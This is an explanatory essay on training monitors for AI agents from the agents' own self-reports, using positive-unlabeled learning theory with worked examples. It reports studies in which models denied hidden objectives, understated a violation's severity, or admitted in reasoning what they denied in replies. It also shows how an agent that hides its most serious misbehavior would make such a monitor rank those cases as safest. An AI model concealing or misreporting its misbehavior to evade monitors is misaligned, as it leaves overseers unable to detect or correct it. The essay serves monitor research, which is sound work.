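# Training monitors on self-reports from agents that have reasons to misreport

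## What is a monitor trained on self-reports?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a web browser or an email account. A company with thousands of agents cannot have a person read everything they do, so developers use a second system, called a monitor, to check them. The monitor reads one case at a time, usually the record of a single run, and judges whether it contains misbehavior. Misbehavior can range from using a leaked answer on a test to sending a user's location to a stranger.

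Some monitors are strong general-purpose models given written instructions on what to look for. Others learn from examples, so they need runs already sorted into good and bad. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) points out two things that make sorting by hand hard: a record can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and violations often look much like legitimate steps of the task. If the agent that did the work will admit to breaking a rule, its admissions provide examples with little effort, and they come from the same kind of work that the monitor will later have to judge.

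A self-report is a statement by the monitored agent that it misbehaved, which developers use as a training label. The agent decides what goes into the training set, and it may have reasons to leave some cases out. How much a monitor can learn depends on which cases are missing and why.

### Cases, labels and errors

A monitor that gives a yes-or-no verdict is a classifier. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) describes the standard way to build one, which starts from pairs (x, y). Here x is all the information available to the learner about a case, and y is the case's true class, which is 1 for a positive (a case that has the property of interest) and 0 for a negative. For an agent run, x might be the transcript, or a list of facts computed from it, such as which tools the agent called and whether it opened a password file. A positive is a run that contains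 misbehavior, whether or not anyone finds out. The learning algorithm searches for a rule that predicts y from x on the training cases, in the hope that the rule will also work on new ones.

Such a rule can miss misbehavior or raise a false alarm, and two rates measure these failures separately. The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent runs that it flags. A monitor that flags 45 out of 50 misbehaving runs and 19 out of 950 innocent ones has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. Even so, 19 of its 64 alarms are false, because innocent runs are much more common. Most classifiers produce a score, and developers choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more misbehavior but also flags more innocent runs.

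Calculating either rate requires knowing y, but builders who rely on self-reports see only x and a third quantity, s, which is 1 if a case carries a label and 0 if it does not. Each case is then a triple (x, y, s).

Bekker and Davis illustrate this with a table of four patients, two of whom, aged 63 and 34, have diabetes. The learner sees each patient's age, family history, fatigue, blurred vision and number of trips to the toilet per day. In the second version of the table, only the 63-year-old has a diagnosis on file, and the other three have a question mark in place of y. The 34-year-old, who is tired and has blurred vision, is now unlabeled, as are the two healthy patients.

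Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier on data like this, where some positives are labeled and everything else is unlabeled. Here the unlabeled cases are the silent ones, the runs without a self-report. A builder who labels every silent case "innocent" can use any standard algorithm, and Bekker and Davis note that people often treat unlabeled cases as negative even though this assumption is obviously false. The resulting classifier predicts which runs the agent reports (s).

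PU learning also assumes that every label is correct, so that s = 1 guarantees y = 1. This doesn't always hold for AI agents. When Golchin and Wetter required models to make at least one call to a monitoring tool, gpt-oss-120b reported itself in about 72% of cases, while a separate judge found misbehavior in only about 57%. False confessions are a nuisance, but they are easier to catch than missing reports because they leave a label that someone can check.

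### The forms a self-report takes

The simplest self-report is an answer to a direct question. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 an ordinary assignment together with a hidden one. In one task, the model had to arrange travel for conference visitors while secretly booking only American Airlines flights, despite their far higher price. The researchers then asked it a multiple-choice question about whether it had a hidden objective, followed by open questions about what the objective was. Such answers are easy to convert into labels, but the model gave more denials and refusals when the researchers skipped the multiple-choice opening and asked more open-ended questions, such as "What is your secret objective?" So s depends on the questioning as well as on the run.

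What the agent admits to also affects what the monitor learns. After Li and colleagues trained the model to be more forthcoming, it described the objective it had been given whether or not it had achieved it, and on some tasks it failed about half the time. A monitor trained on those answers would learn to detect agents with bad instructions, which overlaps with detecting bad acts but isn't the same.

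With a reporting tool, the agent has to take the initiative. In Golchin and Wetter's set-up, the agent can at any point in its work call a function that opens a channel to a monitor, either another AI or a human. The call requires the agent to fill in a form:

- the type of misbehavior, and why it counts as misbehavior
- its severity: low, medium or high
- an exact quotation from the session as evidence
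- a short summary
- the reason for choosing this monitor over the others

This gives a learner much more than a yes or a no, because the quotation shows where in the run to look. The form can still mislead. In one high-severity case, where a planted hint had swayed the model's judgment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash filed a report with the right label but called the problem low-severity. Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5 read every session in full to decide which runs had warranted a report, so y in their experiment is GPT-5's judgment.

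Agents can also make admissions in text that is not addressed to anyone. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a test in which researchers followed up a model's answer with a question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" A monitor that could read the reasoning behind the reply improved more than one that saw only the reply. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming with the user but reveal more in their reasoning. It attributes this to training that does not punish the chain of thought, which lets the model treat it as a private workspace.

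The same run can therefore yield two different labels. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to hold a hidden belief that its user is female. Asked to translate a sentence into French, the model reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine forms. Asked directly whether it believed the user to be male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew and should deny knowing, then replied that it had no information. A builder would record s = 1 after reading that reasoning, but s = 0 after reading only the reply. Cooney and colleagues caution that their training data included reasoning of this kind, so the model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how it arrives at its answers.

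The last form hardly looks like a report, because the monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute) instead of its text. To build one, Cooney and colleagues asked models which country a famous city is in, under instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stick to the lie. They then asked whether the model had lied in its last message, and trained the probe on the activations at the word "yes" or "no". They set the alarm threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of a set of ordinary responses when the same question was asked after them.

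The model's answer determines where the probe reads activations, but the labels come from the researchers' instructions, so a model told to lie is labeled as lying even if it answers "no". In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers relied even less on the model. They wrote both the "yes" and the "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and built a probe from the difference in activations between the two texts.

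These probes are a borderline case, because nobody had to trust the model's word. If a developer ran the same procedure on real work, where no one knows the truth, and used the agent's "yes" or "no" as the label, the probe would be trained on self-reports and would inherit the agent's omissions.

### Why an agent stays silent

Bekker and Davis give two possible explanations for a missing label: the case is negative, or it is positive but the labeling process did not select it. When the labels come from self-reports, a positive case can go unlabeled either because the agent does not know that it misbehaved or because it knows and conceals it.

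Many people have diabetes without knowing it. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a language model that is similarly unaware of its own bad goals, so that it could not report them even if it were honest. Their example is a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model might believe the claim, or it might produce the sentence as a reflex, with no internal sense of saying anything false, and in either case it would have no lie to report.

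The evidence for concealment is more direct, at least where researchers arranged it. In experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1's instructions included a hidden objective and told the model to keep it confidential. Before the extra training, the model denied having any such objective, withholding information it had. Because it was following instructions, this shows that a model can conceal information but provides little evidence of how often one would do so unprompted.

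Golchin and Wetter try to rule out ignorance by design, arguing that modern models are good at calling tools, so a model that does not use the reporting tool is unwilling to report rather than unable. This inference seems hasty, because skill with the tool shows only that a model can file a report once it has decided there is something to file, not that it recognized its own conduct as misbehavior. A model whose answer was influenced by a planted hint, for example, may not have noticed the influence. Golchin and Wetter themselves describe models' ability to report on their internal states as unreliable.

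The distinction between concealing something and not knowing it matters in practice because stronger incentives to report might lead an agent to disclose more of what it conceals, but they won't get it to report what it doesn't know.

Surveys of people have the same problem. Bekker and Davis give the example of a smoker who says she does not smoke, and they cite research suggesting that surveys may underestimate smoking by up to 47%. Stigma makes the problem worse, especially for smoking during pregnancy. Bekker and Davis advise treating a "no" as an unlabeled answer.

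Smoking researchers can check self-reports by measuring cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. In the UK cohort study *Investigating the added value of biomarkers compared with self-reported smoking*, 19% of the young people whose cotinine marked them as active smokers said they did not currently smoke. Another 25% said they smoked weekly or less, which may be the human counterpart of an agent reporting a serious matter as a minor one. However, only 36% of those who called themselves daily smokers had the cotinine levels of an active smoker, so either some of them exaggerated or the test misses some smokers.

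The Canadian study *Heavy smoking during pregnancy as a marker for other risk factors* cites cotinine tests that put non-disclosure of smoking among pregnant women at 13% to 25%, depending on the cut-off. Non-disclosure was more common among women who said they had quit and among those aged 20 to 24.

Without the cotinine test, a smoker who denies smoking gives the same answer on the form as a non-smoker. Similarly, when the agent reports nothing, the training set records x and s = 0, whatever the reason. Studying x more closely helps only up to a point. Suppose that 100 runs look alike to the learner and ten of them carry a self-report. The agent may have misbehaved in ten runs and reported them all, or misbehaved in fifty and left forty unreported, either because it didn't know it had misbehaved or because it chose to hide it. The data are identical in both cases, and another million runs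 of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 10% self-report rate. To choose between the explanations, the builders need an assumption about how reports come about or information from a source other than the agent.

### A running example

The theoretical discussion uses one set of invented numbers. An agent completes 10,000 runs and misbehaves in 1,000 of them. In 800 of these the misbehavior is minor, such as skipping a check and claiming to have done it. In the other 200 it is serious, such as copying customer records out of the company. All 200 serious cases are among 1,000 runs that share a feature visible in the record, such as access to the live customer database. The minor cases are all among the other 9,000 runs.

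| | Serious misbehavior | Minor misbehavior | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the visible feature | 200 | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Other runs | 0 | 800 | 8,200 | 9,000 |
| All runs | 200 | 800 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The monitor's builders cannot see the three middle columns. They have the 10,000 records, can identify the 1,000 runs with the visible feature, and receive 400 self-reports, all true. The other 9,600 runs have no self-report, and 600 of them contain misbehavior. The assumed reporting rate of 40% is generous, since Golchin and Wetter's models reported about 16% of warranted cases on average when reporting was optional.

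The example does not specify which of the 1,000 positives the 400 reports cover. The reports may be a random sample of all the positives, an assumption called "selected completely at random" (SCAR), or they may all come from the minor cases.

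## What can be learned if the reports are a fair sample?

If an agent reports only a random sample of its misbehavior, the reports are still representative. A monitor can learn almost as much from them as from full labels, provided its builders know what share of the misbehavior goes unreported.

This is the SCAR assumption. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, state it as a requirement that every positive has the same chance c of carrying a label, whatever its features x:

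Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x) = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1) = c

Under SCAR, the propensity e(x) is constant, so the chance that an agent reports its misbehavior doesn't depend on the content of the run. The agent is as likely to report stealing customer records as skipping a check. It doesn't have to be honest, because an agent that conceals a random 60% of its misbehavior satisfies SCAR, as does an honest agent whose filing system randomly loses 60% of its reports. The weaker "selected at random" (SAR) assumption lets the chance of a report depend on the content of the run, but only through features that the learner can see.

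### From report rates to misbehavior rates

A naive classifier, trained with every run without a report labeled innocent, estimates Pr(s = 1 | x), the chance that a run with features x has a report. Elkan and Noto's main result relates this to Pr(y = 1 | x), the quantity the builders want.

Only misbehaving runs carry reports, so the chance of a report equals the chance that a run both contains misbehavior and carries a report. That joint chance is a product:

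Pr(s = 1 | x) = Pr(y = 1 | x) · Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x)

Under SCAR the last factor is c for every x, which gives

Pr(s = 1 | x) = c · Pr(y = 1 | x)

The naive classifier's output is therefore too low, but by the same factor for every run, so it still ranks runs correctly by how likely they are to contain misbehavior. A team that has time to read 100 runs a day can read the 100 with the highest scores without knowing c. To get true probabilities, the builders divide the output by c.

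In the running example, c is 0.4. A perfectly representative set of 400 reports contains 80 of the 200 serious cases and 320 of the 800 minor ones. Among the 1,000 runs with the visible feature, the naive classifier estimates a report rate of 8%, and dividing by 0.4 gives 20%. Among the other 9,000 runs, it estimates 3.6%, which becomes 8.9%. Both corrected figures match the true shares, 200 in 1,000 and 800 in 9,000. A real random draw would be a little off. About two draws in three would contain between 74 and 86 serious cases, putting the first corrected figure between 18.5% and 21.5%.

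The identity also implies that an accurate naive classifier never gives a score above c, since Pr(y = 1 | x) is at most 1. With c = 0.4 and the usual alarm threshold of 0.5, the monitor would never raise an alarm, even on a run that is certain to contain misbehavior. The right threshold is 0.5c, or 0.2 here.

Builders can also work out how suspicious a silent run is. Elkan and Noto show that

Pr(y = 1 | s = 0, x) = (1 − c)/c · Pr(s = 1 | x) / (1 − Pr(s = 1 | x))

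For silent runs with the visible feature this comes to 13%, which is right, because 120 of those 920 runs contain unreported misbehavior. For the other silent runs it is 5.5%. Elkan and Noto use these numbers as weights in a second round of training. Each silent run enters the training data twice, once as a positive and once as a negative. A silent run with the visible feature, for example, has a weight of 0.13 as a positive and 0.87 as a negative.

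Elkan and Noto tested both methods on a database of proteins involved in signaling across cell membranes. Its 2,453 records served as labeled positives, and 4,906 records from a general protein database served as unlabeled cases. Earlier manual work had shown that 348 of the unlabeled records were positives, so they could compare their methods with training on full labels. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of positives that a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1. Training on full labels scored 0.947, dividing by c scored 0.931, and the weighting method scored 0.942. The test was fairly easy because 88% of the positives had labels.

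### Building the correction into training

Dividing by c works only if the classifier's outputs are accurate probabilities, and many standard methods don't produce those without adjustment. The alternative is to change what the classifier minimizes during training.

A learning algorithm looks for the rule with the lowest risk, meaning the average penalty for its errors. With full labels, the risk has one part for positives and one for innocent cases. Self-reports provide no confirmed innocent cases, so the second part seems impossible to calculate. But the full set of runs consists of misbehaving runs and innocent ones. The penalty for calling every run innocent, minus the penalty for calling the misbehaving runs innocent, leaves exactly the penalty on the innocent runs. Under SCAR, the reported runs can stand in for all misbehaving runs:

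risk = α · (penalty for calling reported runs misbehaving) + (penalty for calling all runs innocent) − α · (penalty for calling reported runs innocent)

Each bracket is an average over the runs named in it. This is the unbiased PU risk estimator. It is called unbiased because, for any fixed rule, its average over many samples equals the true risk.

Bekker and Davis show that the formula is equivalent to counting each silent run as one innocent case and each report as 1/c positives and 1 − 1/c innocent cases. With c = 0.4, each report counts as 2.5 positives and −1.5 innocent cases. In the group with the visible feature, the 80 reports count as 200 positives and −120 innocent cases. Adding the −120 to the 920 silent runs removes the 120 runs with unreported misbehavior and leaves 800 innocent runs, the correct number.

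Builders who use ready-made software can easily get this step wrong. Many algorithms assume that the unlabeled cases are a fresh sample of all cases, but the silent runs are only those left after the reports are removed. These runs contain a smaller share of positives, (1 − c)α/(1 − cα), as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*. In the example that share is 6.25% instead of 10%, so an unadjusted algorithm subtracts too much. Wang and colleagues found that this mismatch significantly worsens the performance of such algorithms, and they derive an adjustment that is algebraically the same as the counting rule above. No algorithm did best overall in their benchmark, and some of the early, simple methods did well.

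Flexible models such as neural networks create a second problem. The formula subtracts the penalty for classifying reported runs as innocent, so the larger this penalty, the lower the estimated risk. A large network can memorize the reported runs and assign them an ever lower probability of being innocent. The estimated risk then falls below zero, although a true risk can't be negative, and the network has learned nothing about misbehavior that the agent didn't report.

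Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, fix this by setting a floor of zero on the sum of the formula's last two terms, which together represent the penalty on innocent runs. When the sum turns negative on a small batch of data, the training algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorizing. The floor makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

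Kiryo and colleagues illustrated the problem by training a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. For comparison, they trained the same network in the ordinary way on 100 even and 50 odd digits. On new digits, the unbiased estimator began with a lower risk than ordinary training but ended with a higher one. The non-negative version finished with the lowest risk. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the non-negative version to data in which, as one would expect with agent misbehavior, positives are rare and some of the unlabeled ones are hard to tell from negatives.

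Unlabeled runs can be more useful than confirmed innocent ones because they are easier to collect in large numbers. Kiryo and colleagues cite a rough criterion by which PU learning has a tighter error guarantee than ordinary training when α/√(number of reports) + 1/√(number of unlabeled runs) is smaller than (1 − α)/√(number of confirmed innocent runs). With 400 reports, 10,000 unlabeled runs and α = 0.1, the sum is 0.015, so the builders would need about 3,600 confirmed innocent runs to do as well by ordinary training. The criterion assumes SCAR, a model that isn't too flexible, and a known α.

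### Where does c come from?

So far the builders have simply known that c is 0.4. If they know either c or α they can calculate the other, because the share of runs with a report, here 4%, equals c times α. The reports alone don't reveal either one. In the example, all of the following fit the same 400 reports:

| Label frequency c | Misbehaving runs among the 1,000 with the feature | Misbehaving runs among the other 9,000 | Class prior α |
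|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 (8%) | 320 (3.6%) | 4% |
| 0.4 | 200 (20%) | 800 (8.9%) | 10% |
| 0.08 | 1,000 (100%) | 4,000 (44%) | 50% |

SCAR holds in every row, and the two groups rank in the same order in each. The value of c cannot be below 0.08, because that would imply more than 1,000 misbehaving runs among the 1,000 with the feature. The builders can therefore conclude only that between 4% and 50% of runs contain misbehavior.

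Getting a single number requires a further assumption. The strongest one in common use is that the classes are separable, meaning that no innocent run looks like a misbehaving one. A weaker assumption requires only one purely positive region, which is some recognizable type of run that always contains misbehavior. Suppose that 50 runs uploaded customer records to an outside address, that this is never legitimate, and that 20 of the 50 carry a report. Then c is 20/50, or 0.4, and under SCAR the same reporting rate applies to all other misbehavior. Irreducibility is a still weaker assumption, which requires only that the distribution of innocent runs is not a mixture that includes the distribution of misbehaving runs.

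These assumptions can fail badly. Neither group in the running example is purely positive, so a method that treats the group with the highest report rate as pure would estimate c = 0.08 and 5,000 misbehaving runs instead of 1,000. Elkan and Noto's preferred estimate of c is the naive classifier's average score on reported cases, and their proof that it works requires separable classes. When they tried it on artificial data with a true c of 0.2, they got 0.193 from 20 labeled cases. In the running example it gives 0.044, and dividing the 8% report rate by 0.044 yields a probability of 180%. That error is easy to spot because no probability can exceed 100%, but the estimate of 5,000 looks plausible.

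Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, note that most estimators of α assume irreducibility or something stricter, and that these conditions are generally hard to verify. They instead assume that two features are independent within a class. Suppose that among innocent runs, the length of a run is unrelated to the time of day. If misbehaving runs tend to be both long and late, the two features will be correlated in the full set of runs. The builders can subtract the reported runs from the full set in growing proportion until the correlation disappears. The remaining runs should then be the innocent ones, and the amount subtracted gives α. The paper also provides a statistical test of the independence assumption that doesn't require fully labeled data, but the builders still have to find a suitable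 pair of features.

The builders can avoid the problem by using outside information, and Bekker and Davis suggest earlier studies or a small dataset with full labels. If people checked 500 randomly chosen runs and found misbehavior in 50, the builders would know that α is 10%, give or take about 3 percentage points, and could then use the 400 reports for the rest.

### What if nobody knows α?

Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, worked out how much a learner can guarantee without this information, even when SCAR holds. They compare its error rate with that of the best rule in its class, where the class is the set of rules that the learner can choose from. Without α or some further assumption, no learner can guarantee an error rate lower than

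max(α, 1 − α) / min(α, 1 − α)

times the best rule's. With α = 0.1, that is a factor of nine.

The proof uses only one kind of run. Suppose that all 10,000 runs look identical to the learner and that 400 carry a report. This could happen because 10% of the runs contain misbehavior and the agent reports 40% of it, or because 90% contain misbehavior and the agent reports about 4.4% of it. The learner can't distinguish these cases from the data, but it has to label this kind of run either innocent or misbehaving. Whichever label it picks, in one of the two cases it is wrong about 90% of the runs, while the opposite label would be wrong about only 10%.

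Mansouri and Ben-David also show that a learner can get arbitrarily close to this limit with enough data. It picks the rule that minimizes the share of all runs flagged plus the share of reported runs missed. A factor of nine is still a poor guarantee when misbehavior is rare. In the example, a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong about only 10% of runs, so the learner is guaranteed a lower error rate only if the best rule is wrong about fewer than about 1.1% of runs.

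Two conditions reduce or remove the factor of nine. If some rule in the class makes no errors (the separable case), nine times its error is still zero, so the learner can come as close to perfect as it likes without knowing α. Otherwise, a rough estimate of α helps a great deal. If the builders believe that α is 15% when it is really 10%, Mansouri and Ben-David's bound drops from nine times the best error to about twice. Knowing α exactly removes the factor, but the amount of data needed still grows faster than in the separable case. Halving the permitted gap from the best rule takes about four times as many cases instead of twice as many.

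### Lies in a board game

Researchers have used PU learning to detect deception since at least 2014, when Ren, Ji and Zhang published *Positive Unlabeled Learning for Deceptive Reviews Detection*. *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to self-reports. It applies PU learning to messages from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. The dataset, which Peskov and colleagues introduced in 2020, contains 17,289 private messages from 12 complete games, labeled by both senders and recipients. A sender's label is in effect a self-report, because the sender knows whether the message was a lie.

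Senders have a strong reason to hide their lies from the recipient, because lying can win the game. They have much less reason to hide them from researchers, since a label in a research dataset presumably has no consequences for the player. An agent whose reports might lead its developer to retrain it may have more reason to hide its lies from the developer.

About 4.5% of the messages carry a lie label. Kuwar and colleagues treated the rest as unlabeled and set the class prior to 5%, which assumes that about nine in ten lies are labeled. Their detector combines a fixed language model, BERT, with hand-built features such as hedging words and changes in the game score, and has only 1,345 adjustable parameters. Its macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for lies and for truthful messages, was 0.60. The six other models they tried scored between 0.39 and 0.55.

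That result is modest, since a detector that called every message truthful would score about 0.49 by doing almost perfectly on the truthful messages and getting zero on the lies. If PU-Lie's F1 on truthful messages is around 0.95, its F1 on lies is only about 0.25. It is also unclear how much PU learning contributed, because the closest competitor with the same kinds of features used a much larger network, and Kuwar and colleagues describe tuning the alarm threshold only for PU-Lie. The test labels also have the same gaps as the training labels, so if PU-Lie catches a lie that the sender didn't admit to, that counts as a false alarm.

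## What happens when the most serious cases go unreported?

An agent that expects trouble for admitting misbehavior has the most to lose from admitting its worst cases. Suppose the agent in the running example reports half of the 800 minor cases and none of the 200 serious ones. The builders again receive 400 true reports, and c is still 0.4, but a monitor trained on these reports now ranks the serious cases as the safest group of runs.

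None of the 1,000 runs with the visible feature has a report, so the naive classifier learns a report rate of 0% for them and 4.4% (400/9,000) for the other 9,000 runs. The builders then divide both rates by 0.4.

| | True share with misbehavior | Estimate from representative reports | Estimate when serious cases go unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the visible feature | 20% | 20% | 0% |
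| Other runs | 8.9% | 8.9% | 11.1% |
| Total number of cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The estimate misses all 200 serious cases and counts 200 cases that don't exist among the other runs. The estimated total is still right, because the correction yields 400/c cases whatever the reports are about, so comparing the total with a known α can't reveal the error.

Under SCAR the naive classifier at least ranked the runs correctly, but here it ranks the runs with the visible feature last. A team that reads 100 runs a day, highest scores first, will spend 90 days on the 9,000 runs without the feature before it opens one that has it. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random misbehaving run above a random innocent one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Training on representative reports gives 0.56 in this example, which is low because the monitor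 has only one feature to use. Training on the selective reports gives 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

Testing the monitor on reports held back from training won't reveal the problem either. Bekker and Davis note that under SCAR, the share of reported cases that a monitor flags is a fair estimate of its true positive rate. A monitor that catches 90% of minor cases and no serious ones would score 90% on this test, but its true positive rate across all cases would be 72%.

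The builders could notice the error if they had checked 500 random runs to find α and had kept the details of each run. About ten of the 50 positives in that sample would have the visible feature, but the monitor predicts no positives among runs with that feature.

### How selective reporting distorts the sample

The relation between reported misbehavior and all misbehavior follows from Bayes' rule. Let f₊(x) be the share of all positives that have features x, and f_l(x) the share of reported cases that have them. (For continuous features these are probability densities, and f_l is called the labeled density.) Since every report is true, the reported cases are simply the positives with s = 1, so

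f_l(x) = Pr(x | s = 1, y = 1) = [Pr(s = 1 | x, y = 1) / Pr(s = 1 | y = 1)] · Pr(x | y = 1)

The numerator in the brackets is the propensity e(x), the denominator is c, and the last factor is f₊(x). This gives

f_l(x) = (e(x)/c) · f₊(x)

The label frequency c is the average of e(x) over all positives. The training data therefore overrepresents misbehavior that the agent reports more often than average and underrepresents misbehavior that it reports less often. Under SCAR, the ratio e(x)/c is 1 everywhere, so the reported positives have the same distribution as all positives.

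In the example, e(x) is 0 for the group with the visible feature and 0.5 for the other runs. Serious cases make up 20% of the misbehavior but (0/0.4) · 20% = 0% of the reports. Minor cases make up 80% of the misbehavior and (0.5/0.4) · 80% = 100% of the reports. By the same reasoning with s = 0, serious cases make up a third of the unreported misbehavior.

Builders who know e(x) can invert the formula to get f₊(x) = c · f_l(x)/e(x), which gives more weight to reports of rarely reported kinds of cases. This works only if e(x) is above zero for practically every positive. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, call this the positivity condition and, like earlier researchers, assume it holds. Their method needs a score for each labeled positive, giving the probability that a case like it is positive. A group without any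 reports has no labeled positives to score, and the formula becomes 0/0.

### What the silence depends on

Statisticians sort missing data into three classes, which go back to Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s, according to what the gaps depend on. In a survey about smoking, answers are missing completely at random if the post office loses a random tenth of the forms. They are missing at random if young people skip the smoking question more often than older people, but smokers and non-smokers of the same age skip it equally often. An analyst who knows everyone's age can correct for those gaps. Answers are missing not at random if people skip the question because they smoke, and then knowing their ages isn't enough to correct for the gaps.

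*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) sets out three matching classes for learning from positive and unlabeled (PU) data. "Selected completely at random" (SCAR) corresponds to the lost forms. "Selected at random" (SAR), where the propensity e(x) depends only on visible features, corresponds to the question that young people skip. The paper gives the example of medical records, where a diagnosis appears only if the patient visits a doctor, and whether she does depends on the severity of her symptoms and her socio-economic status. Everything else is "selected not at random" (SNAR).

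As Bekker and colleagues point out, the match with Rubin's categories is inexact. Only positives can be labeled, so whether a label is missing always depends on the class. By Rubin's definitions, all PU data are therefore missing not at random, even under SCAR. SCAR and SAR describe only how labels are distributed among the positives. Usage also varies. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (Kumar and Lambert, 2023) applies "selected not at random" to any labeling that depends on the features, including what others call SAR.

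The running example satisfies SAR. All misbehavior in the group with the visible feature is serious and all misbehavior elsewhere is minor, so the reporting rate depends only on that feature. The monitor still fails because the learner isn't given each group's reporting rate, and one of those rates is zero.

Whether an agent reports a case may also depend on something the record doesn't show, such as intent. Suppose an agent sent a customer file to an outside address in 100 runs, 50 times by mistake and 50 times deliberately, and left the same record each time. It reports 80% of the mistakes and none of the deliberate transfers, for 40 reports in total. Because the learner sees only the record, e(x) is 0.4, the average reporting rate across the two intentions. The labeled-density formula still holds, and builders who somehow knew this rate would correctly infer 100 cases, though not which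 ones were deliberate.

The estimate becomes wrong when the mix of intentions changes. If a later version of the agent sends 90 of the 100 files deliberately, it submits only eight reports. Dividing by the old reporting rate of 0.4 gives 20 cases instead of 100, so the monitor seems to show a sharp improvement just as the agent gets worse. When the reporting rate depends only on visible features, a rise in one kind of misbehavior doesn't cause this error, because the rate stays the same among cases that share those features.

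### Are the clearest cases the likeliest to be reported?

Builders who don't know e(x) might still know something about its shape. He, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Instance-Dependent PU Learning by Bayesian Optimal Relabeling*, assume that the clearest positives are the likeliest to get a label. They measure clarity by the probabilistic gap,

Δ(x) = Pr(y = 1 | x) − Pr(y = 0 | x)

which is 1 for a case that is certain to be positive and −1 for one that is certain to be negative. The assumption is that e(x) rises with Δ(x).

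If e(x) rises with Pr(y = 1 | x), the naive classifier still ranks cases correctly, because the chance of a report is the product of the two. Bekker and Davis describe how the same assumption can be used to find innocent cases. An unreported case is treated as reliably negative if its observed gap, Pr(s = 1 | x) − Pr(s = 0 | x), is smaller than that of every labeled case.

The assumption is plausible in medicine. Bekker and Davis observe that diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose, and Kumar and Lambert observe that severe cases are more likely to be diagnosed. A patient with severe symptoms wants the doctor to know about them, but an agent that has committed a serious violation may want to hide it.

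In the running example, the true gap is −0.60 for runs with the visible feature and −0.82 for the others. The assumption implies a higher reporting rate in the first group, where the actual rate is zero. The order of the observed gaps is reversed, at −1 and −0.91, so the rule labels all 1,000 runs with the visible feature as reliably innocent, including the 200 serious cases. Another method in Bekker and Davis's survey clusters the data and treats any cluster without labeled positives as negative, which could produce the same result. A monitor trained on such labels would treat access to the customer database as evidence of innocence.

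But clear misbehavior isn't always serious. An agent satisfies the assumption if it admits whatever a reader of the record would spot anyway and conceals only what looks ambiguous, even if some of what it admits is serious. The assumption fails when the agent conceals cases that already look suspicious based on the features.

Kumar and Lambert do not rely on the link to clarity. Their algorithm groups the labeled positives into subtypes and estimates the number of hidden positives in each. It requires every hidden positive to have labeled counterparts with similar features, and they warn that it may otherwise underestimate the total. In the example, the serious cases have no reported counterparts from which to form a subtype, so the algorithm could be expected to find at most the 400 hidden minor cases. The estimated total would then be 800 instead of 1,000.

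### Two worlds with the same data

A better algorithm can't solve the problem, because the data lack the necessary information. Two different worlds could produce the same data. In the first, 200 of the 1,000 runs with the visible feature contain serious misbehavior, and the agent conceals all of it. In the second, these 1,000 runs contain no misbehavior. The other 9,000 runs are the same in both worlds and include 800 cases of minor misbehavior, half of which the agent reports.

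The learner sees only x and s. The features x have the same distribution in both worlds. The chance of a report is e(x) · Pr(y = 1 | x). For runs with the visible feature, this is 0 · 0.2 = 0 in the first world and also 0 in the second, where those runs have nothing to report. For the other runs, it is 4.4% in both. The joint distribution of x and s is therefore identical, so any dataset, however large, is equally likely in both worlds, and the learner will produce the same monitor in each.

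That monitor has to do badly in at least one of the two worlds. Suppose the runs with the visible feature look alike and the monitor flags a fraction q of them. It then misses a fraction 1 − q of the serious cases in the first world and raises 1,000q false alarms in the second, so catching 90% of the serious cases in the first means raising 900 false alarms in the second. Recording more features doesn't help by itself, because any 200 of the 1,000 silent runs could be the concealed cases.

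Knowing α would distinguish these two worlds, since it is 10% in the first and 8% in the second. But it wouldn't distinguish the first from a third world that also has an α of 10% and produces the same data. In this third world, the runs with the visible feature are innocent, and the other 9,000 runs contain 1,000 minor cases, of which the agent reports 40%. The SCAR correction reconstructs this world.

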